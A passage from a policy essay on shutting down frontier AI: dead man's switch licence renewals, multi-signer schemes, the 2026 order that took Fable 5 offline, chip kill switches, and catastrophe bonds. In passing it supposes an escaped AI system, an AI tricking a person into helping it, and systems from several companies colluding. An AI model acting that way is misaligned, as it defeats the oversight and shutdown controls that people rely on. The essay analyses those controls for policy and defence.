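| One week | 52 | 5% | 3.5 days |
| One month | 12 | 1% | 15 days |

A shorter period therefore stops dangerous systems sooner and safe ones more often. If the period is *T* days, the average number of false shutdowns a year is 365*f*/*T*, and the average delay is *T*/2. Multiplying the two gives

(365f ÷ T) × (T ÷ 2) = 182.5 · f

*T* has dropped out, so halving the delay always doubles the number of false shutdowns. Reducing both requires making each renewal more reliable. If *f* fell to 0.01%, daily renewal would have about a 4% yearly chance of a false shutdown, lower than the chance for weekly renewal in the table.

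The best period depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *C* be the cost of a false shutdown, *r* the number of times a year that a system really needs stopping, and *h* the harm it does on each day of delay. The yearly cost is

C · 365f/T + r · h · T/2

and it is smallest when

T = √(730 · f · C ÷ (r · h))

Suppose a false shutdown costs $1 billion, a system needs stopping once every ten years, and each day of delay costs $1 billion. With *f* at 0.1%, the best period is about 2.7 days. If hospitals and power companies depend on the system and a false shutdown costs $100 billion, the best period rises to about 27 days.

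The formula assumes that harm builds up evenly, so it doesn't apply to an AI system that could do all its damage in an hour.

Operators could also apply for renewal early. Applying two days before each deadline would give them two days to repair a broken server or reach an official who forgot to sign. But each new licence would then start before the old one ended, so a system would run two days longer on average after a refusal.

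### Any three signatures out of five

Requiring several signers makes it harder for one official or government to misuse a renewal scheme, but it can also make accidental shutdowns more common. Buterin's plan for weekly international signatures requires all three signers, so if each missed 0.1% of its deadlines, about 0.3% of renewals would fail.

A scheme with five signers that accepts any three signatures can lose two signers and still renew. It fails only if at least three signers fail in the same round. There are ten ways to choose three signers out of five, so the chance is about

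10 × 0.001³ = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million.

| | All of three | Any three of five |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one renewal lapses by accident | 0.3% | About 1 in 100 million |
| Chance of a false shutdown in a year of weekly renewals | 14% | About 1 in 1.9 million |
| Signers who must refuse to stop a system | One | Three |
| Signers an attacker must control to keep a dangerous system running | All three | Any three |

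The five-signer scheme still works fairly well with careless signers. If each signer missed 1% of the weekly renewal deadlines, the chance of a false shutdown in a year would be about 0.05%, compared with 79% under a scheme that had three signers and required all of them to sign.

These figures are too optimistic if the signers share equipment. If a fault in common software disabled all five signers once in every 10,000 renewals, the yearly chance of a false shutdown under weekly renewal would be about 0.5%, thousands of times higher than in the table. The O2 outage was this kind of failure, since the same Ericsson software disrupted operators in several countries on the same day. Signers would need different software, suppliers and staff to get most of the benefit of having several signers.

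The drawback of this reliability is that three of the five would have to see the danger, and if they all relied on the same safety report, they would probably all miss it.

### Falling back to an older model

Even a deliberate and justified shutdown could hurt people who rely on the system. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt businesses. Darren Guccione, who runs another security company, thinks smaller firms are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few frontier models. Large companies can afford to spread their work across several.

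Under one proposed remedy, called safe fallback, developers would keep an older or weaker model ready and send customers' requests to it whenever the newest model had to stop. A hospital that used the newest model to check drug doses, for instance, would use last year's model until the problem was over. Regulators already require hospitals to have backup power, and they could similarly require backup models for important services. Developers and their customers would have to test the change beforehand, because software written for one model may not work properly with another.

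A fallback would make a dead man's switch much easier to accept. If the fallback preserved 90% of the service's value, a false shutdown would cost $10 billion instead of $100 billion. For a system that could cause $1 trillion in harm, the minimum chance of danger that justifies stopping by default would fall from about 9% to about 1%. The best renewal period in the earlier example would fall from 27 days to about eight and a half.

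Some services would need a backup sooner than others. A student can wait a few hours for an AI tutor, but a system that controls machinery may need a replacement within seconds, which means keeping the older model loaded on idle chips. The older model may also share the weakness that caused the shutdown. If criminals had found a way round the new model's safeguards, the same method might work on the old one. If developers spent five years building on models that turned out to be untrustworthy, the last safe version might be too weak to do the work.

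Fallback also conflicts with the simplest kind of offline licensing, because a chip whose licence expires stops running every model, including the backup. Designers could reserve some chips for backup models and license them separately, or use the more flexible hardware that returns to a permanently approved set of rules. They could also tie the licence to a particular model, but then the chip would have to identify which model it was running.

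### Renewal without review

A scheme that rarely refuses anyone can become a formality. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a related complaint about the pending American kill-switch bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He warns that companies may do only what the rules require and stop competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety".

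Renewals are especially open to this problem because nearly all of them should be granted. Suppose a system becomes dangerous once in ten years, and officials renew its permission every week. They should refuse only one of the 520 renewals in that time. An official who signed every form unread would make the right decision 99.8% of the time. A diligent official whose tests wrongly signaled danger 1% of the time would raise about five false alarms for each real one, and would probably face complaints about all five. Officials would therefore have good reason to become less diligent over the years.

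Regulators could separate the signature from the review. A weekly signature would confirm only that authorised people were still in control, while a thorough review every few months would examine the evidence about the system. The reviewers could still refuse the next signature whenever they found something alarming.

An AI regulator could also test whether its officials are reading the applications they approve. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to check that screeners are paying attention. Similarly, the regulator could occasionally add an application with a serious fault and count how many reviewers approve it. This would catch officials who had stopped reading, but not those who read carefully and didn't understand the danger.

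### Attacks on the renewal

An attacker has to send a convincing order to misuse a kill switch, but may be able to misuse a dead man's switch just by preventing a message from arriving. The attacker could flood the regulator's website with traffic, cut its connection, or use ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. An opinion piece in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, objects to mandatory kill switches partly because they could introduce new vulnerabilities across many systems at once.

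The sums at stake would attract criminals. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its models would lose about $137 million in revenue each day they were off. A $20 million ransom would look cheap, and paying it would encourage the next attack. The danger is greater if one signature keeps every cluster in the world running, because everyone affected would press the signers to pay.

Longer licences help here, because an attacker must keep blocking renewals until existing licences run out. Weekly licences with two days of overlap would give defenders two to nine days to restore the service. Staff could also carry Petrie's licences in by hand if the internet connection failed. If any three of five signatures were enough to issue a licence, an attacker would have to disable at least three signers.

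The signers could also prepare a batch of emergency licences and lock them away. If a company could open the batch by itself, it could keep running even after the signers had genuinely refused it a licence. Splitting control between several custodians would reduce that risk, but some of them would have to remain reachable during an attack.

None of these measures protects against the people who legitimately control the renewals. They could threaten a company by declining to sign, without needing ransomware.

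### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The US government has already shown how quickly it can take a leading AI model away from the public. On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards intended to prevent misuse.

The letter barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a licence. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Customers could still fall back on the company's other models, though nobody had planned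 this.

The controls lasted 18 days. By 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Around 100 organisations reportedly regained access. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models.

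The government and Anthropic gave very different reasons for the dispute. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, takes the government's case from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon work. He said the government used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

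### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, without consulting the public first, that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from all countries. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

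The main legal doubt is whether letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it. Users send questions and receive answers, but not the model's weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review draws a close comparison with the rules for ordinary software, which don't favour the department. Under those rules, showing a foreigner inside the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer does not count as an export, even though people can sometimes work out the program's human-readable code from it.

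Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible but unsettled. He notes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. If the order covered only the weights, most customers could have kept using Fable 5, while foreign researchers at Anthropic might have lost access to the model they were supposed to repair.

The decision also had few checks within the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

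### Who should be able to refuse

Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set the standards and the procedure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for something similar only days before the letter. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside experts judged unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic had particular reason to want that protection because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting.

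Others drew a similar lesson. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a proper law the government will keep stretching tools made for other purposes. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that all software has vulnerabilities and asks whether the government can now shut down an American AI laboratory whenever somebody finds one. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, proposes a new agency to review AI security, with emergency powers and safeguards against capture by the companies it oversees.

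The AI Kill Switch Act would address part of this criticism by giving one official, the homeland security secretary, a defined power. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But all three serve the same president, so consultation would be a weak defence against a political order. In another Lawfare article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains unclear who would make the decision, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

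Requiring companies to renew their authorisation could make abuse harder to see. To stop Fable 5, the government had to write a letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. Lawyers could then examine the rules it cited. Under a renewal scheme, officials could stop a model by losing an application or asking for one more document. To challenge this, the company would first have to prove that the delay was really a refusal.

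American law already addresses this problem, but in a way that conflicts with a dead man's switch. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, a licence for a continuing activity generally stays valid until the agency decides on a proper and timely application to renew it. Congress would have to exempt AI systems from this rule and give companies some other protection in return.

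Judicial review could check officials' power to refuse renewals. The law could require officials to give written reasons for every refusal, and a judge could order a renewal if the reasons were poor. The review would have to be fast, because a court that took months would offer little help to a business that could not survive for weeks without its main product. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the Fable 5 order on 23 June, 11 days after the letter, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

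Courts could also make a shutdown too slow. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials have a quick legal way to cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. Anthropic's models went offline within hours because the company obeyed, but the paper found that if companies refused to cooperate, the government would realistically have to go through the courts.

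One compromise would let a refusal take effect at once but expire after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it. Officials would then face something similar to a dead man's switch, losing their power to keep a system off if they could not justify it in time. But a dangerous system might restart because a court was slow. For the most dangerous systems, lawmakers might prefer to keep the system off and compensate the company if the refusal turned out to be wrong.

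### Licences that work for everyone or no one

Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would have offered strong protection in June, because officials could not have used them against Anthropic alone. Rozenshtein relays reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

But a regulator with only that kind of licence would probably hesitate to act against one reckless developer, and the delay could do more harm than the abuse the scheme was meant to prevent.

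A narrower version would apply to models, not to every chip. Under an equal-treatment rule, if officials refused permission because a model could do something dangerous, they would have to refuse it to every model that could do the same thing. Anthropic argued that applying the standard used against Fable 5 to the whole industry would essentially halt all new frontier models. With this rule in place, the government would have had to accept that result or withdraw its order against Fable 5. Officials could still stop a single company that had been careless with its own security, as long as they applied the same test to its competitors.

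### Why Nvidia and China object

An American licence scheme could also give Washington power over computers in other countries, which worries foreign governments. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to American proposals for tracking exported chips, and to American experts' claims that the technology to locate and remotely shut down Nvidia's chips was already mature. It published no technical evidence of a hidden switch.

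Nvidia denied the accusation. In a blog post on 5 August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It gave the authorities a way to read private messages, but researchers found flaws in it, and the public did not trust it. Reber did not object to monitoring tools that a chip's owner chooses to use.

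Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since Chinese customers would be unlikely to buy chips that the US government could turn off, but the security argument still deserves an answer. It applies more strongly to a secret switch with one master key than to a published design that needs signatures from several organisations. Reber's preference for voluntary tools is harder to reconcile with a dead man's switch, because an owner who could turn off the licence check would do so when a shutdown was most needed.

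American legislation has so far concentrated on locating chips rather than shutting them down. The location checks in the Chip Security Act, which was still pending in early December 2026, could not shut down a chip, but suspicious buyers may see them as the first step towards a system that could.

Suspicion can also undermine safety. CyberScoop's opinion piece warns that a kill-switch law would reinforce European fears that Washington could cut off American technology at will, and notes that Europe is already developing alternatives. If foreign buyers turn to chips with no licence check, the scheme will cover less of the world's computing power.

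Supporters of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees propose an open design that rival countries can inspect. Inspection could show that the chip sends no secret messages and that no hidden key exists. But a published design doesn't prove that a factory followed it, so buyers would need to take apart a random sample of their chips. Openness also doesn't remove the shutdown switch itself. If the American government held all the keys, even a perfect inspection would confirm China's fear that the United States could turn off the chips.

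The keys would therefore have to be shared. Suppose that the United States and one of its allies held two of five keys, China and one of its partners held two more, and a neutral body held the fifth, and that any three keys were enough to renew. Neither side could shut down the other's chips by itself, or keep its own running against everyone else's objections. But whenever the two sides disagreed, the neutral body would decide, which would make it one of the most powerful institutions in the world and an obvious target for bribery, threats and spying.

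## Whether bonds would price the risk and change what developers do

Bonds avoid the dispute over who holds the keys because they leave every AI system running. They can prevent a disaster only if investors charge more for dangerous systems than for safe ones and developers change their behavior because of the charge. The best evidence on whether this would happen comes from pandemics and oil wells.

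### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Investors who buy a hurricane bond can study more than a century of storms. AI catastrophes have no such record, and a few quiet years reveal very little. Suppose a developer's systems run for four years without a disaster big enough to trigger its bond. If the chance of such a disaster is *p* every year, the chance of four quiet years in a row is

(1 − p)^4

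This drops to 5% only when *p* reaches about 53%, so by the usual statistical standard the clean record rules out only yearly chances above that. Reti and Weil assumed an expected loss of 2% a year. Ruling out yearly chances above 2% would take a clean record of about 148 years.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a deeper difficulty: nobody can list all the disasters that frontier AI might cause, so investors don't know which events need a probability. When a new drug might damage the liver, by contrast, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and need to learn only how often the drug causes it. The paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be.

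Every year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and requires insurers to estimate their losses from it. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want a similar exercise for AI. The government spends only $4–7 million a year running the whole terrorism insurance programme, so an AI version would be cheap to try.

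The exercise covers what an attack would cost but not how likely it is, and a bond's price depends on both. If investors knew that a disaster would wipe out their principal but could not tell whether its yearly chance was 0.1% or 5%, the fair coupon could differ by a factor of 50. The underwriters in *Dark Speculation* would also estimate probabilities, but for the worst scenarios they would have no record to check their estimates against.

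### What the pandemic bonds paid

The World Bank once sold bonds against pandemics, a similarly unfamiliar danger. Jim Yong Kim, then its president, promoted the idea by quoting the economist Lawrence Summers, who had said that investing in health made sense to anyone who could do basic arithmetic. Five years later, Summers called the approach "a dumb idea" in a private email, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020).

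The bank sold the bonds in July 2017, along with similar contracts called swaps, to help the world's poorest countries fight outbreaks. Together they provided up to $425 million. World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payout, all of which an outbreak had to meet:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since it began.
- It had produced at least 250 cases.
- It had killed at least 250 people in countries eligible to borrow from the bank.
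- It had killed at least 20 people in each of two or more countries.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially, according to an outside firm, AIR Worldwide.

Under the bonds' terms, the COVID-19 outbreak began on 31 December 2019. An early check found that the outbreak had not met the conditions for a payout. In mid-April 2020, more than 15 weeks after the start date, AIR Worldwide reported that it had. The bank divided the money among 64 countries on 27 April and had transferred all of it by 30 September.

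The bonds and swaps came in two classes. A coronavirus could release only about a sixth of the $275 million in the first class, but all of the $150 million in the riskier second class. The total was therefore

16.67% × $275 million + $150 million ≈ $195.84 million

or about $3 million per country on average. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums.

The delay drew most of the criticism. Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* compares it with how quickly costs rose in the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The World Health Organization estimated that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month. The monthly cost was $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. A bond that takes over three months to pay therefore misses the period when money can do the most good. Felix Stein, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, called the payouts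 "too expensive, too slow and too small" in Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*. The bank did not renew the cover when it ended in July 2020.

The bonds did pay nearly twice what donors had spent on premiums. When the outbreak met the last condition, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, less than 1% of the world's total. Artemis pointed out that their case count had risen to 35,195 by 24 April, so the money might still have arrived in time to help. But these countries could test few people, and many more may already have been ill.

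### When the harm and the payout don't match

The pandemic bonds suffered from basis risk even before COVID-19. They paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2019, because the contract required at least 20 deaths in a second country and neighbouring Uganda had recorded only a few. A separate fund of donors' cash sent $50 million instead. The bonds did pay in 2020, but the amount had little to do with what countries needed. It came to about 0.15% of the $130 billion that some people wanted the World Bank to raise for poor countries.

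Basis risk would also weaken an AI bond's effect on safety. Suppose a developer's systems have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The trigger detects 70% of catastrophes, but it also goes off by mistake in 0.5% of the years without one. The yearly chance of a payout is

0.7 × 1% + 0.5% × 99% ≈ 1.2%

Victims would get nothing from three catastrophes in ten, and about four payouts in ten would follow events that weren't catastrophes. Investors would set the coupon according to the 1.2% chance of losing their money, whether or not a catastrophe caused the loss. If the developer halved the chance of a catastrophe, the chance of a payout would fall only to about 0.85%. The coupon would drop by less than a third, so the developer would get much less than full credit for making its systems safer.

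Simpler triggers have done better. A Caribbean insurance fund announced within hours of the 2010 Haiti earthquake that it would pay, because it needed to know little more than the earthquake's magnitude. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* also cites Peruvian and Mexican earthquake bonds as successes. The Center for Global Development argues that pandemics are harder to insure this way because their effects depend so much on how people behave. AI disasters would probably be similar, because the damage from a flawed model depends on what its users have connected it to and how quickly they notice the flaw.

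### What a high coupon would mean

Even with a perfect trigger, the coupon would not directly measure the danger, because investors also charge for how badly a loss would hurt them. An AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their shares at the same time as their bonds.

Suppose a disaster would cut investors' wealth by 30%, and an extra dollar is worth more to them the poorer they are, in inverse proportion to their wealth. Losing a dollar in the disaster would then feel like losing

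1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $1.43

in normal times. Investors would want a premium of about 2.9% a year to accept a 2% chance of losing their principal, before adding anything for doubts about the 2%. If they bought more AI shares the following year, they would demand a higher coupon, although the systems were no more dangerous.

An AI catastrophe could cost the wider economy far more than the direct damage. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the September 2001 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which lost lives and property account for only $56 billion. They warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could wipe out several trillion dollars of economic output. AI shares could also crash without any disaster if profits disappointed, and frightened investors would then charge more to bear almost any risk.

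Comparing two developers' coupons would be more useful than studying one alone. A general panic would raise both, but if their bonds had the same trigger and one paid 14% while the other paid 10%, the gap would mostly reflect what investors thought of the companies.

### Why nobody can profit from predicting extinction

A bond's price contains almost no information about the risk of human extinction. Let *e* be the chance of extinction, and let *p* be the chance of a disaster that triggers the bond but leaves the investors alive. A safe asset pays back *r* for every dollar, and the bond pays back *R* if nothing goes wrong. After extinction, neither is worth anything to anyone. An investor who cares only about the average return will therefore accept the bond when

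(1 − e − p) · R = (1 − e) · r

With *p* at 2% and *r* at 1.04, increasing the chance of extinction from zero to 10% raises the bond's return, *R*, from 1.061 to 1.064, or by about a quarter of a percentage point. If extinction were the only danger, *p* would be zero and investors would accept the same return as on the safe asset however likely extinction was, so a low yield would not mean that they thought humanity was safe.

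People who correctly foresee extinction can't profit by betting against the bond either, since nobody would be left to pay them. Interest rates might reveal more, however. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from a standard rule in economics,

i = ρ + σ · g

where *i* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* is how much people discount the future, *g* is economic growth, and *σ* measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, which raises *ρ*. People who expect to be much richer soon also have little reason to save, which is why *g* matters. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

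Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, should therefore raise interest rates whether it makes people rich or kills them. Chow and colleagues used a forecast that gave it a 45% chance of arriving by 2043, and calculated that the 30-year real rate should be 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected it. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI for at least 30 to 50 years, or the market was badly wrong and someone could make a lot of money.

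You can use such a forecast by borrowing, even if the market never corrects itself. If you think there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, and you borrow $10 without interest, you expect to repay only $5. But borrowing lets you spend money sooner without making you richer, so you don't accumulate the wealth to move the market.

The other way is to bet that interest rates will rise. Several readers of the post doubted this would work. One argued that the bet depends on when the rest of the world notices, so a trader could be right about AI and still lose. Another, who trades interest rates for a large hedge fund, agreed that nobody in that market was talking about AI causing a huge increase in growth. But he said the market rarely prices in events more than a year or two away, and that a war or a pandemic could ruin a ten-year bet even if the forecast was accurate.

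Chow and colleagues answered that every trade relies on other people eventually changing their minds, and that government bond markets are among the best-functioning markets ever. This is a fair reply for a slow transformation that investors can watch, but not for a sudden extinction. The original post accepts that the market might never have time to correct in that case.

Their model also implies that people could learn little about AI safety from interest rates, even if investors were perfectly informed. The predicted rate was 5.8% if transformative AI was certain to be aligned and create enormous wealth, and 6.3% if it was certain to be unaligned and kill everyone.

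### If nobody buys the bonds

Reti and Weil would read a failed bond sale as a sign of danger, but it could equally mean that investors couldn't tell under what conditions they would lose their money. Readers of the proposal asked its publisher, AI Frontiers, what would happen if an AI system tricked a person into helping it, or if systems from several companies worked together.

Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. The table shows what it should believe after a failed sale, using made-up but reasonable figures for how investors would react.

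| | Clear trigger | Vague trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the sale fails if the risk is high | 80% | 95% |
| Chance the sale fails if the risk is low | 20% | 85% |
| Chance the risk is high, given that the sale failed | 50% | 22% |

A bond's failure to attract investors is a serious warning if its trigger is clear, but it means almost nothing if the trigger is vague, because investors would probably have stayed away anyway.

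Strong demand for a bond can also be a misleading sign of how investors judge the risk. Investors wanted far more of the World Bank's pandemic bonds than it had to sell, less than three years before the worst pandemic in a century. They may have thought a pandemic unlikely, but they may also have liked the high coupon or noticed that the conditions for a payout would be hard to meet.

Two developers with very different safety records could investigate why a bond fails to sell by offering bonds with identical triggers on the same day. If neither bond sold, the trigger would be the likely reason. If only the safer developer's bond sold, investors would probably be worried about the other developer's systems.

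### What bonds did to Texas oil producers

There is much better evidence on whether financial requirements change how companies behave. Oil producers are supposed to plug wells they stop using, because an open well can leak oil, gas and salty water. Small producers often went bankrupt instead and left the wells to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to have a bond or similar cover. According to *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), insurers based their prices on a company's finances and safety record.

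*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the rule's effects by comparing similar companies that had and had not yet come under it. From March 2002, the rule applied to each company when it next renewed its annual operating licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when they came under the rule.

The worst producers largely left. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that the share of companies that quit at their yearly renewal rose from about 10% to 16%. The share rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of companies and stayed at about 7% among the largest fifth. The smaller companies also cut production by about 5% when they came under the rule, compared with about 1% at renewals in the years before and after.

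| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies leaving the industry in a year | About 10% | About 16% in the first year |
| Wells abandoned by departing companies | About 16 a month | About 3 a month |
| Violations of environmental rules | | About 23% lower |

Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The evidence on abandoned wells and violations is weaker than the evidence on departures, because it mostly compares the years before and after the rule, and other things changed too. But violations of water-protection rules by large producers hardly changed over the same period, so the rule probably caused much of the improvement among small producers.

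### Bonds that were too small

The Texas bonds did not solve the problem, partly because they covered so little of the cost. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* puts them at about $2,500 a well for a large operator, while plugging a well costs $20,000–40,000. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, whose owners went out of business without plugging them. About 159,000 more wells are inactive and could be orphaned if their owners fail. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* gives the national cost of leaving the clean-up to government as $151.3 billion.

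Companies can also escape a clean-up bill by selling the well to a buyer who can't pay it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that producers often sell wells that earn little, and that the buyers tend to have low revenue. The sold wells produce about as much as similar wells that stay with their owners, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

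American law requires coal mining companies to post a bond for restoring the land, but regulators let some large companies promise to pay out of their own resources instead. Three of the biggest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with such promises outstanding. Until they arranged other guarantees, the public was relying on bankrupt companies to pay for the restoration.

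### From oil wells to AI developers

The Texas evidence suggests that a company will behave differently if it must persuade an outsider to back it financially before it can operate. A bond can have this effect without covering the full cost of an accident, because even a small bond forces a reckless company to seek backing from an insurer who has seen its record.

However, the insurers in Texas could compare thousands of producers and draw on a long history of leaks and violations. An AI insurer would have only a handful of developers to compare and almost no serious accidents to learn from. Inspectors can also check that a well is plugged, but they can't confirm that a model will never cause a disaster.

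Company size makes the Texas evidence harder to apply to frontier AI developers. The rule mainly affected small producers, and four-fifths of Texas producers had revenue of less than about $1 million a year. The largest producers, which could already afford to plug their wells, hardly changed. Frontier developers are far larger, but they resemble the small producers when the risk is a $1 trillion catastrophe, because they could not pay the full damages.

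The bond would need to be the right size, though. A Texas bond of $2,500 covered 6–13% of the cost of plugging a well. If each of the five developers in Reti and Weil's example had $100 million of cover, each developer's cover would be 0.01% of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe, a share at least 600 times smaller than the Texas bond's.

A developer could also copy the oil companies' methods of avoiding responsibility. It might put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets, or license the model to a small company that would go bankrupt after an accident. To prevent this, a law would have to make the bond follow the model to its new owner and make the parent company liable for its subsidiary.

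### Ten million dollars or a week's delay

The premium in Reti and Weil's example is $10 million. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in less than two hours, and one with $10 billion does so in about nine. Halving such a premium would hardly persuade a company to delay a profitable product.

A rough calculation shows how big the bond would have to be. Suppose a week of extra testing would halve the danger, and that it would cost the larger developer a week's revenue, about $960 million. Under Reti and Weil's assumptions, the developer pays 10–14% of its cover each year, so halving the premium saves 5–7%. To save $960 million in one year, it would need cover of

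$960 million ÷ 7% ≈ $14 billion

to

$960 million ÷ 5% ≈ $19 billion

That is several times the $3–5 billion that Reti and Weil hope the whole market could reach. The calculation probably overstates the cover needed, because a company that delays a new model still earns money from its older ones, and the lower premium might last for several years. If the delay cost a tenth as much, $1.4–1.9 billion of cover would be enough, and a bigger market might supply that for one or two companies.

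Bonds would matter most if regulators made cover a condition of a licence. The fact that more firms left the Texas oil industry suggests that the threat of being refused cover can affect behaviour more than a modest price change can.

### Less care after the sale

The moral hazard could be strong. Suppose an accident that would cost a developer $400 million has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a safety measure costing $3 million a year would halve that chance. Without a bond, the measure saves the developer an average of $4 million a year, so it is worth buying. If a bond covers the whole loss for a fixed coupon, the measure saves the developer nothing. If the coupon is five times the expected loss and falls as soon as the risk does, the measure saves $20 million a year.

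The bond could therefore make the developer either more or less careful, depending on how quickly and accurately the coupon changes. Supporters also propose leaving the developer responsible for the first part of any loss, say $1 billion. Trout and colleagues note that paying a fixed sum when a measurement passes a threshold reduces moral hazard, since the developer receives no more money if it lets the damage grow. But such a trigger brings back basis risk and gives the developer no reason to prevent the event that releases the money.

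Regulators could measure the effect by copying the timing of the Texas rule. They would require companies to obtain cover on dates chosen by lottery, then compare near misses and safety spending before and after. Five frontier developers are too few for a reliable result, so the trial would work better among smaller companies that sell AI agents.

### Auditors, claims and traders

A coupon that depends on a safety score gives developers a reason to look for a generous auditor. A score that lowered the coupon from 14% to 10% would be worth $4 million a year with $100 million of cover, and $600 million a year with $15 billion. Bonds large enough to change what developers do would therefore also give them a much stronger reason to influence the auditors.

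Having a neutral body assign the auditors, as Papyshev and colleagues propose, would help. Investors also offer some protection, because they lose money when an inflated score hides a danger, and they could hire their own auditors. To see how serious the problem is, regulators could have two auditors examine the same system, one chosen and paid by the developer and the other assigned at random. If auditors chosen by developers regularly gave higher scores, their scores shouldn't set the coupon.

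Disputes over whether a disaster had met the trigger could also delay payment to victims. Investors would have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and a strong incentive to hire lawyers. The World Bank avoided much of this by appointing AIR Worldwide in advance to decide whether its bonds had been triggered, although the bonds' detailed conditions still took months to satisfy. A government could also pay victims at once and collect the money from the bond later. The World Bank did something similar in 2020, when it committed its own funds to poor countries before the bonds had paid.

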